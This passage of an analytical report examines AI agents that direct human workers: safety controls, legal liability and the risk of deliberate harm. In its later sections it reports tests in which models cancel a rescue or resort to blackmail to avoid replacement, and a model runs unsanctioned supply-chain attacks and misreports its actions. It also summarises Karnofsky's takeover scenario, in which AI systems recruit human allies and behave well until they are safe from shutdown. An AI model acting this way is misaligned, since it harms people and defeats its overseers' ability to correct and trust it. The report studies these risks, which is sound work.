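| 5. Separate requester and approver | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | An approver who knows the site |
| 6. Limits on one requester | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Knowing which orders share a requester |
| 7. Single-job review | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | The harm being visible in one order |

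The register rates lower for malicious users and hijacked agents because either might enter false information. If an agent hires a stranger without permission, the job may never reach the register. Management of change ranks below the register only because it applies to fewer jobs.

Separate approval does little to prevent an honest mistake if the approver relies on the same outdated floor plan as the agent. Limits also do little, because such a mistake can cost almost nothing.

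The first three controls are the most useful against a split instruction. Locks and inspections can work even if nobody realises that the jobs are connected, and the register can reveal the connection. Management of change helps if one of the jobs alters the site. Separation and limits may happen to stop one part, but single-job reviewers will approve every part if each order looks ordinary.

### Barriers and detection

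Locks rank first because they are physical barriers. A padlock on a pump works equally well whether the planner meant to kill someone or made a mistake because they were tired, and nobody has to know which. Detection is harder because people or software must recognise a pattern and act on it before the worker does the job.

Some barriers can also control the order of events, which a list of approved jobs can't do. Human Reliability notes that sites sometimes use trapped-key interlocks for frequent, high-hazard tasks. In a typical design, a worker must turn off a machine's power to take the key out of its power switch, and needs that key to open the guard. The key then stays in the guard until the worker closes it, so nobody can turn the power on while the guard is open.

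A building manager could use the same idea for two exits. Taking either door out of use for maintenance would require the same key, and the key would stay in that door until it was back in service, so a locksmith couldn't close both at once. But a mover could still leave a shelf in front of one of them. Barriers protect only against the actions their designers had in mind, and offices and shops have far fewer barriers than chemical plants do.

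They also can't ensure that a needed job gets done. If an agent cancels the yearly test of a safety valve, there is no switch to lock or restart to inspect.

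## Who is responsible for an order given by an AI

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If one of its orders injures someone, a court can hold only a person or a company responsible, and it may find that nobody is. Criminal liability usually depends on who meant the harm, which is hard to establish when software chose the job. Liability under employment and safety law depends on who was in charge of the work, which is often easier to establish.

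### Crimes committed through an unknowing helper

English courts dealt with unwitting helpers centuries before AI existed. In the sixteenth-century case *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died. The court convicted the husband of murder, even though his innocent wife had handed over the apple.

Under the legal doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unknowing helper to commit a crime counts as having committed it personally. The "agent" is the helper, so in a case involving AI it would be the hired worker. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, applies the doctrine to such workers in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*.

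Suppose a user wants to trap people in a stock room and has an AI agent hire a mover to push a shelf in front of the fire exit. The mover is innocent, and the user is as guilty as if they had pushed the shelf themselves. Using an AI agent changes little, because the agent is just one more instrument. If an outsider hijacked the agent by planting an instruction in a delivery note, the outsider is the guilty one, though it may not be possible to find them.

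The doctrine fails when the user wanted only floor space and the AI agent chose to block the exit. It passes blame from the mover to whoever directed the mover, which in this case was a program. Krook points out that software has no legal personhood and lacks the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. Philosophers and lawyers call the result a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers could not predict their behaviour.

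A British case shows how much criminal responsibility can depend on whether a person or a chatbot is speaking. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot called Sarai that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. English law requires very little encouragement to make someone an accessory. In a 1997 case, the court thought that answering "oh goody" to a plan for murder would be enough. Krook concludes that a person who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty.

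### Krook's scenarios

In Krook's first example, an agent exceeds a lawful instruction. A user tells it to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people on the freelance site Fiverr to found the company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked. Because the user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, only workers who knew they were helping to set up a pyramid scheme could be liable.

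Responsibility is harder to assign when the user is anonymous. The user may have hidden behind a shell company or run an open model that needs no account, so nobody can find the prompts. Prosecutors then can't tell whether the agent obeyed a criminal instruction or departed from an innocent one. The worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to find a way to blame that worker.

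Krook also imagines a user starting a few agents, which start more agents, which hire people. Each branch has only its own part of the plan, like a cell in a terrorist organisation. If the agents come from different developers, each developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the combination would do.

Krook analyses these three scenarios and two more, a user who sets out to commit a crime and a group of users acting together. For each of the five, Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the 20 results, only one is clear liability, for the criminal user. In ten, liability depends on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

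Krook treats the nine as evidence that the law needs reform, but five of them are the AI agent itself, which nobody expected to be put on trial. Counting defendants is also a poor way to measure a gap in liability, because if a court convicts the user of a robbery and acquits the developer, somebody has still been held responsible. Stronger evidence is that nobody is clearly liable in four of the five scenarios. But the analysis does not separately list the platform or an employer that put the agent to work, and those are often the parties best placed to prevent harm.

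The gap is wider than Krook suggests when a user asks for one crime and the agent commits a larger one of the same kind. Krook, citing a 1985 ruling, thinks the user is liable for both if they foresaw that the larger one was possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that the user intended to help with the larger crime, so a prosecutor has more to prove.

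### Proposals for users and developers

Krook rejects punishing AI agents because a user could open a new chat and carry on after one agent was punished, while a penalty on the whole model would affect every other copy of it. Another proposal would group each user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can hold money and pay fines. Krook thinks this helps with accountability but leaves gaps in it, and so considers how people and companies could be held responsible.

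Krook proposes a new offence for users who knowingly bypass a model's safety guardrails. He also proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, which would make users responsible whether or not they intended harm or were careless. Krook acknowledges that the new offence could apply to researchers who bypass guardrails to test them, so it would need an exception.

Krook's model for strict liability is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the damage it does. A user who releases an agent they know to be dangerous would be liable in the same way. But a user can hardly know that an agent is dangerous if it has never misbehaved, so requiring knowledge brings back much of the difficulty that strict liability is supposed to remove. The Act itself doesn't require knowledge for species that the law classes as dangerous, so the owner of a tiger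 has to pay even if the tiger had always been gentle.

The Animals Act also deals only with compensation. It seems fair to make a company pay for an injury that its agent caused, since the company benefits from the agent and can buy insurance. Convicting an office manager of a crime because of an old floor plan is much harder to defend.

Krook doubts that the law could require a person to approve what agents do, because agents make hundreds of small decisions and constant review would make them too slow. That is a good objection to approving every web page an agent opens, but it is weaker for work orders, such as sending someone to move a shelf, because they are distinct events and far less frequent. A stronger objection is that the person approving the order may not know that the shelf would block a fire exit either.

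Krook applies an Australian doctrine called systems intentionality to developers. Under this doctrine, a company's policies and practices can show its state of mind, so a developer that did no serious safety testing could be reckless even if no single employee was. Krook would add strict liability for risks to society as a whole, modeled on laws against chemical pollution.

Neither idea helps much with the blocked fire exit, because one blocked door is not a risk to society and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where the door is. Systems intentionality would be more useful against the company that runs the agent, for example if the company let the agent write and approve its own maintenance orders.

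### Should a $25 worker carry the risk?

Krook's proposal for workers is the least convincing. Krook first suggests only that courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care, such as asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money. In the conclusion, Krook extends strict liability to workers, again for risks that are common knowledge, but gives no separate argument for this harsher rule.

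Strict liability suits a chemical company because it controls its plant, can pay for precautions and can insure itself. A mover who earns $25 for a job can do almost none of this. The mover can't see the locksmith's order, and an hour spent investigating the client might cost more than the job pays. When the user is anonymous, strict liability would punish the person who is easiest to find, who may also have known the least.

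A duty of reasonable care, judged by what the worker could see, seems enough without strict liability. Under that duty, the mover would have to refuse to block a marked fire exit, but would not be blamed for a locksmith who arrived later. Krook's position has some merit, because some workers surely suspect a crime and avoid asking. But Krook notes that wilful ignorance may already count as a guilty mind, so a prosecutor may not need strict liability to convict someone who opens a hundred email accounts with a shared password.

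### Safety law does not wait for intent

The responsibility gap is much smaller in a workplace. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and other people affected by the business, as far as is reasonably practicable. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone meant harm, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

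A company's safety duty can extend to other firms' workers. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of Associated Octel, a chemical company, after a fire at its plant burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank. Octel argued that the contractor controlled how the job was done, but the judges held that the repair was part of Octel's own business.

By the same reasoning, a factory would struggle to blame the software if its agent sent a technician to open a running pump, because the factory chose the agent and gave it its permissions. Safety inspectors can therefore routinely deal with honest mistakes, which criminal law handles badly. The duty falls on businesses, though, and a private person who hires a stranger through an app may not have it.

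### Who the employer is

The AI agent Luna instructs the staff at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, but Andon Labs employs them itself, which avoids the question of who their employer is. When Luna recommended firing an employee, Andon Labs made the final decision. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs staff checked the legal and ethical implications before carrying out the dismissal.

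The arrangement is less clear for the people who built the shop. Blooloop reports that Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them afterwards, and hired a contractor to make furniture and put up shelves. Andon Labs describes these people as gig workers, so its assurance that everyone at the shop is its employee can hardly include them. If a painter had fallen while following Luna's instructions, a court would have had to decide who was in charge of the painting.

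If no company comes forward, the first problem is to identify the other party to the contract. The lawyer writing for JURIST lists three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows a program to form a contract for the person using it, even if that person never looked at the terms. This makes the account owner the natural candidate, but a worker on RentAHuman may have no way to find out who that is.

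Being a party to the contract doesn't make someone an employer. The JURIST commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee, and that few things specify a job as exactly as a machine does. Courts do consider control. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes and fares. But in January 2026, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers.

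Exact instructions are also weak evidence of employment when the worker is hired for only one job. A customer who tells a mover exactly where to put a shelf doesn't become the mover's employer. The argument for employment is stronger for someone like a barista at the Stockholm café, who takes instructions from the same agent every week.

Subcontracting can hide the employer even without AI. The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, has suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour. An AI agent that hired workers through a platform that uses subcontractors would add another layer between the worker and whoever wanted the work done.

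### The EU's rules for platforms

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the most detailed attempt to regulate software that manages people. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The law must presume that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. States must also ensure that the employer is clearly identified.

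Platforms have several duties concerning their automated systems:

- **Transparency.** They must tell workers which kinds of decision the systems take or support, and on what main grounds, by the first working day at the latest.
- **Human oversight.** At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. The staff responsible need the authority to override the software and protection from dismissal for doing so. Only a human being may suspend a worker or close an account.
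- **Explanation.** Workers can ask for the reasons behind an automated decision and discuss them with a contact person. If the platform refuses to pay, it must give written reasons.
- **Safety.** Platforms must assess the risks that the systems pose to workers' health and safety, as a summary by the European Parliament explains. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, adds that they may not use the systems to put undue pressure on workers, and must provide channels for reporting problems such as violence and harassment.

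The ban on undue pressure addresses a danger that workers already face. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A mover worried about ratings might well follow an order to put the shelf in front of the exit.

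However, the safety duties protect "platform workers", whom the directive defines as people with an employment relationship. Someone who is really self-employed gets the explanations but not the safety assessment. The directive also requires human oversight only for decisions about workers, so a person must decide whether to suspend the mover's account, but not whether the shelf should go there.

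The directive also may not cover RentAHuman. It applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, so the jobs in Porto and Budapest would fall within its territorial scope. But it covers only platforms that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. RentAHuman could argue that it only introduces people to clients, and that the client's agent makes any automated choice of worker. A factory that sends orders to its own technicians is not a platform in this sense.

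Most EU countries have not yet fully written these rights into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that 23 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, listed the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already met parts of the directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not even published a draft.

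The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and platforms still face some regulation in the meantime. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The AI Act and the American states

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. Its high-risk uses include systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. Such systems will need automatic logs and human oversight, and employers will have to tell workers about them. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

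The wording is narrower than it seems. An agent that picks a technician because of past performance probably counts as high-risk. One that sends the technician nearest the pump may not, although its order could be just as dangerous. The legislators were mainly worried about unfair treatment of workers, but a system that treats workers fairly can still send someone to the wrong valve.

Lawmakers did not postpone the duty to disclose. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That would matter for an agent like Luna, which did not tell job applicants that it was an AI, according to AI Directory. It is less clear that a listing on a website counts as an interaction. The disclosure also would not tell the worker who owns the agent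 or what the job is for.

American rules vary by state. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to give workers written notice of automated systems used in employment decisions, and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Newsom thought the notice requirements were too broad. In Illinois, a law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Both measures concern decisions about a worker's employment, and neither would require a person to check a work order for danger.

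### What the rules leave out

| EU rule | Must workers learn that software is involved? | Must anyone keep records? | Must a person approve a work order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, once in national law | Yes, about the platform's own systems | Evaluations of the systems and data on the workforce | No, only suspensions and similar decisions |
| AI Act, disclosure duty | Yes, if they interact with the AI | No | No |
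| AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes, if their employer uses such a system | Yes, automatic logs | No, but a person must be able to step in |

The last column shows the largest gap. These rules all treat the worker as the person a bad decision might harm, and none is designed for a worker who unknowingly harms somebody else. They also don't cover work orders that never reach a worker. If an agent cancels a safety valve test, no worker is owed an explanation, because nobody has lost a job or any pay. Safety law does cover the cancelled test, but usually only an inspection or an accident will reveal it.

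An investigator would need records of the agent's instructions and the documents it read, because a work order alone can't show where it came from. Krook points to the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for courts ordering companies to preserve chat logs. But a preservation order can't recover records the agent's owner has already deleted. And if an agent chooses movers only by price and distance, the AI Act may never require its owner to keep any records.

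## How likely deliberate harm is and how large it could be

An employer can prevent many harmful work orders without knowing whether anyone intended the harm. Intent still matters because an agent that intends harm may keep trying until it succeeds, while one that makes a mistake has no reason to repeat it.

Deliberate harm could start with a user who asks for it or with the AI system itself. Users already buy help with fraud on RentAHuman, and the four AI models that Köbis and colleagues tested mostly cheated when told to. It is harder to find out whether a model would choose a harm that nobody asked for, and almost all the evidence on this comes from tests.

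### A model that could cancel a rescue

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known of these tests. Researchers gave models from several developers a goal and access to email at a fictional company, then created a conflict between each model and the people it worked for.

In the most extreme scenario, the AI system, called Alex, monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it considered unimportant, as LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in a commentary. An executive named Kyle opposed the goal in Alex's instructions and planned to wipe Alex. Kyle then became trapped in a server room where the conditions would soon be fatal. This set off an automatic emergency alert, and nobody would come to help him if Alex cancelled it.

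Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model, and most models cancelled the rescue in more than half of their runs. According to Willison, the only three that cancelled it less than half the time were Claude Sonnet 4 (22%), GPT-4.5 Preview (7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0%). In one of the few runs where GPT-4.5 cancelled the rescue, its reasoning included the phrase "a clear strategic necessity to cancel the emergency service dispatch".

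Alex didn't have to persuade a worker to do anything. As with a cancelled safety inspection, nobody was there to refuse.

The researchers also ran a control version in which the model had no reason to kill Kyle, and they excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of the alerts in that version. The published rates therefore probably reflect a motive rather than confusion about how to operate the alert system. But a model that cancels rescues for no reason is also dangerous, and a building manager would probably want to know which models were excluded.

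Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert in 100 runs, so LawAI goes too far in concluding that current models have virtually no hard red lines when their goals or survival are at stake. The model's true cancellation rate could still be as high as about 3%. Sonnet 3.7 was also the model behind Claudius, the shopkeeper that invented a conversation with a nonexistent colleague, so a model can do well on this test and still issue orders based on things that never happened.

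Results also varied a lot between versions of the same model. In another of the study's scenarios, where models could leak confidential documents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, but Claude Sonnet 3.6, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini models leaked them 99% or 100% of the time. A company therefore has to test its agent again when it installs a new version.

Anthropic called the study's scenario contrived and wrote that it had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. The researchers had left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had put the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful choice unusually obvious. The models may also have suspected a test. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test.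 That could mean that tests understate the danger, or that a model behaves worse in runs where it happens to take the story seriously.

The study is good evidence that a model can choose a person's death over its own replacement without anyone asking it to. All of the models it tested are now out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this.

### Going beyond the task in 2026

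More recent tests have looked at a less dramatic failing, in which an agent takes a narrow instruction as permission for much more. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes one such test. Its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so that they install the attacker's code themselves.

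GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, did so less often.

AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity to measure what GPT-6 Astra would attempt. The rate with the filters on should be lower. Other language models simulated everything the model encountered, so no real system was at risk.

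Several earlier incidents that put real systems at risk prompted the test. AISI lists reports, from its own staff, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reuters, of AI systems that went beyond a cybersecurity evaluation without permission. Some attacked real targets outside the exercise. These incidents are more worrying than any simulation, but they happened during tests of hacking ability, where the model was meant to attack something and only had to get the limits wrong to attack a real target.

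None of this involved hiring people or ordering repairs. But when Mehta and Deshkumar wrote about agents exceeding their authority as a source of harmful orders, their best evidence was a few marketplace listings that a person might have posted. The evidence that agents exceed their authority is now much better, at least in software. The fake identities also matter, because a worker's best protection against a strange order is often to check who sent it.

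On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without asking for further directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

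Overstepping and misreporting would make each other worse in an agent that gives work orders. The agent might send a technician to a pump that nobody asked it to touch, and if it also misreports what it did, its owner may not find out. Requiring someone else to approve each order would help with overstepping. Misreporting is harder to deal with, because the owner needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot write to.

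OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal. That ability would make an agent attractive for running a maintenance queue, so the models companies most want to use this way may also be the ones that most need watching. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's tests found the problem and that the company cancelled the launch because of it. But these accounts give no failure rates, so "worse than its predecessor" could mean a small difference or a large one.

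### What tests can't settle about ordinary use

In ordinary use, by contrast, the agents that have managed real workers, such as Luna and Mona, have mostly been forgetful and clumsy. There is no public case of one ordering a job with the aim of hurting somebody.

Tests and ordinary use are both poor guides to how often deliberate harm would occur in the other. Testers put models in situations that hardly ever arise and often remove the safeguards, so their rates are far too high for everyday factory work. Ordinary use understates the risk because few agents have had the chance to give dangerous orders so far, and a deliberate one might be taken for a mistake.

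A test can also easily miss rare behaviour that matters once an agent is widely used. If an agent chose a harmful order once in every 100,000, a test of 100 orders would find nothing 99.9% of the time. But if a thousand sites each let the agent issue 1,000 orders a week, it would choose a harmful one about ten times a week. These numbers are invented, and most of the ten orders would probably fail or do little damage. Still, an employer needs safeguards such as padlocks even when a developer honestly reports a clean test.

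### Three sizes of harm

How much damage a deliberate order could do depends on what it aims at, and the evidence gets thinner as the harm gets larger.

A local accident hurts one person or a few people in one place, such as someone trapped behind a blocked fire exit. It takes only one or two ordinary jobs, and the experiments on obedience suggest that many workers would do them. If the two women at Kuala Lumpur airport told the truth, people have also used unwitting helpers to kill without any AI. There is no recorded case of an AI agent's work order injuring anyone, but local harm is still by far the most plausible of the three because each step has worked at least once on its own.

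Serious industrial harm, meaning many deaths or the destruction of a plant, can result from a few routine jobs, as it did at Piper Alpha. But nobody planned that disaster, and anyone trying to cause it would have needed a good deal of luck. The evidence that an AI agent would attempt anything similar comes entirely from simulations of other situations, such as Kyle's server room and AISI's imaginary software projects.

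The size of an industrial accident depends mostly on how much energy or hazardous material is already on the site, and much less on how many people the agent can direct. A shortage of workers would therefore do little to limit this kind of harm, though it would greatly hinder an AI that had to build something first.

A catastrophe would overwhelm a whole country or the world, and the most extreme would cause human extinction. For harm on this scale, there are no accidents or experiments to study, only arguments about what AI systems could do if they tried.

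### The case for very large harm

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the clearest of these arguments in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had imagined a mind far cleverer than any human.

The numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power it takes to train and run AI systems. Training a system takes far more than running a copy of it. Karnofsky assumes the first human-level system will be trained around 2036, and whoever trains it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

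Karnofsky addresses AI systems' lack of bodies by comparing them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though those humans couldn't touch anything on Earth.

AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because people would legally own it, the authorities would find it hard to recognise as a threat. From there, the AI systems could get robots and weapons. Karnofsky mentions that "unwitting, or allied" humans might help manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

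Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch the computers off would make things harder for the AI systems but not stop them, since they could behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. There would probably be warning signs, but fighting could still break out quickly, as it can in civil wars despite warning signs.

Much of this depends on the premise that the AI systems want to defeat humanity and work together to do it, which the post openly sets aside for later. Without that premise, the several hundred million copies are workers with different employers. Karnofsky calls the details of how they could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative". Still, the comparison with the other planet does answer the claim that software is harmless because it has no hands. It is much weaker as an account of the first few steps, when the AI systems have no headquarters and have to find allies one at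 a time.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest how AI systems could come to direct a great many workers without recruiting anyone secretly. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could cause very rapid industrial growth in three stages. The first is "AI-directed human labour", which could start soonest because it needs no new robots. The second is robot factories that build more robot factories, and the third is extremely small machines.

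In that stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, and an AI system would watch what they did and give each of them advice in real time. It would also coordinate large projects by following everyone's actions and adjusting the plan. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold:

- Better direction could make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today.
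- Better planning could make the average firm about three times as productive.
- Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move into manual work, which might double output again.

Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to about ten. Some of the gain may be counted twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also expect that regulation and people's ability to adapt will slow things down. AI-directed labour is still the first phase in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill.

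The note is mainly about growth, and its argument doesn't require a hostile AI, but it describes an economy in which people take instructions from AI all day. A mover who gets an instruction through an earpiece every minute will have lost the habit of stopping to think about each one, as they might if an app sent them one odd job a month. The order to put a shelf in front of the north door would be one of several hundred that day.

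But honest mistakes are so likely partly because the agent can't see the room, and the cameras would fix that. An AI system watching through the mover's phone might notice the exit sign. So this kind of economy could well have fewer accidents than today's and still be more exposed to a system that meant harm.

### The case for limits

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most careful attempt to find an upper limit. It was published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American.

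Vermeer's team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads were used. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which could be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out extinction through a combination of pathogens or very powerful greenhouse gases, but thought that either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

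They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people.

The last of these rules out an AI that acts only through work orders. As society collapsed, the AI would lose the workers who carried out its instructions and the technicians who kept its computers running. It would need machines of its own to finish, which is why the AI systems Karnofsky describes use people to get robots.

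The RAND study is less reassuring about harms smaller than extinction. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", so a disaster that killed a billion people would count as a failure for the AI. The Sociable, a news site, reports that the team thinks AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Because the study was about extinction, it isn't evidence that AI agents can't do much damage in a chemical plant.

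The think tank's critics also dispute the conclusion about extinction. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that had gained control over a population could order some people to make weapons, perhaps for a bogus reason, and could take as long as it liked. That may be true, but it assumes the AI is already in control, and the hard part is gaining control while people can still refuse its orders.

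There are also more ordinary obstacles, and they apply at every scale.

Hired workers are slow and unreliable. Bengt got eight rejections before it found somebody to assemble a gym, and Luna couldn't keep an employee in the shop. Current marketplaces would also quickly run out of people if an agent needed thousands of them in one region. These problems hardly matter for a single errand, but they could ruin a project that takes years and depends on every part arriving on time. Each delay also gives people more time to ask what the project is for.

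Police can trace a payment from a worker back to whoever funded the account, because the escrow service and the card company both keep records. But the trail may end at a shell company, or at an honest business whose agent someone else hijacked. Payment records are also more useful for catching the culprit than for preventing the harm, unless a bank or platform notices a suspicious pattern while the jobs are still open.

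Dangerous equipment takes skill to operate and is usually kept behind locked doors. This is probably the main reason to think an agent that hires outsiders could cause local accidents far more easily than industrial ones.

All three obstacles shrink if the agent works inside the company's maintenance system. The technicians are already on the payroll, so an order creates no new payment, and they have the keys and training that a stranger lacks. Physical barriers, such as personal locks and inspections, and the technicians' own judgement could still prevent harm. The argument that harm would be limited is therefore rather weak for an agent that a factory has trusted with its repairs, though it is strong for a lone agent with a credit card.

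### How long a secret would last

Large plots are also thought to fail because someone talks. The physicist David Robert Grimes turned this idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have been exposed long ago.

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is

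φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three real scandals and assumed that each had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The mass surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year. It had lasted up to six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about it. The highest value, about 245 in a million, came from a scandal over false forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 people over six years.

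Suppose an AI system needs ten years to build Karnofsky's headquarters and recruits 1,000 people who know its plan. With the low value of *p*, φ is 0.0041 and *t*φ is 0.041, so the chance of exposure is 4%. With the high value, φ is 0.217 and *t*φ is 2.17, so the chance is 89%.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, low *p* | Chance of exposure, high *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
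| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 89% |

A range from 4% to 89% is too wide to be a useful estimate, but the model suggests that secrecy is a serious obstacle only for large groups over long periods. Even with the high value, fifty people would nearly always keep a secret for a year.

The original paper contained a mistake, which Grimes (2016) fixed five weeks later in *Correction*. Multiplying φ by *t* is right only if the number of people stays constant. Otherwise, φ has to be integrated over time. The first version implied that the probability that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. The examples above have a constant number of people, so the correction doesn't affect them.

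For very large groups, the formula's result also depends on the unit of time. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula gives at most one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know the secret. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes counted time in weeks and found that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms workers would have an even chance of coming out within five weeks. With the same *p* and time counted in years, the formula gives about 36 weeks. For a thousand people or fewer, the choice of unit makes little difference.

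The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes more basic criticisms in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). The real *p* may be lower, because all three scandals came out and nobody can count the secrets that never did. The number of people who knew is also a guess. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency had understood the whole programme, the *p* from that case would be a hundred times higher. And a leak doesn't always expose anything. Other insiders had described the agency's surveillance before Snowden, but few people paid attention until he supplied documents.

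Hagen also points out that a plot needs to stay secret only until it succeeds. This may be the most important criticism for harm through work orders, because workers can block an exit or restart a pump in a morning. If somebody talks the following week, it will help investigators but come too late to prevent the harm.
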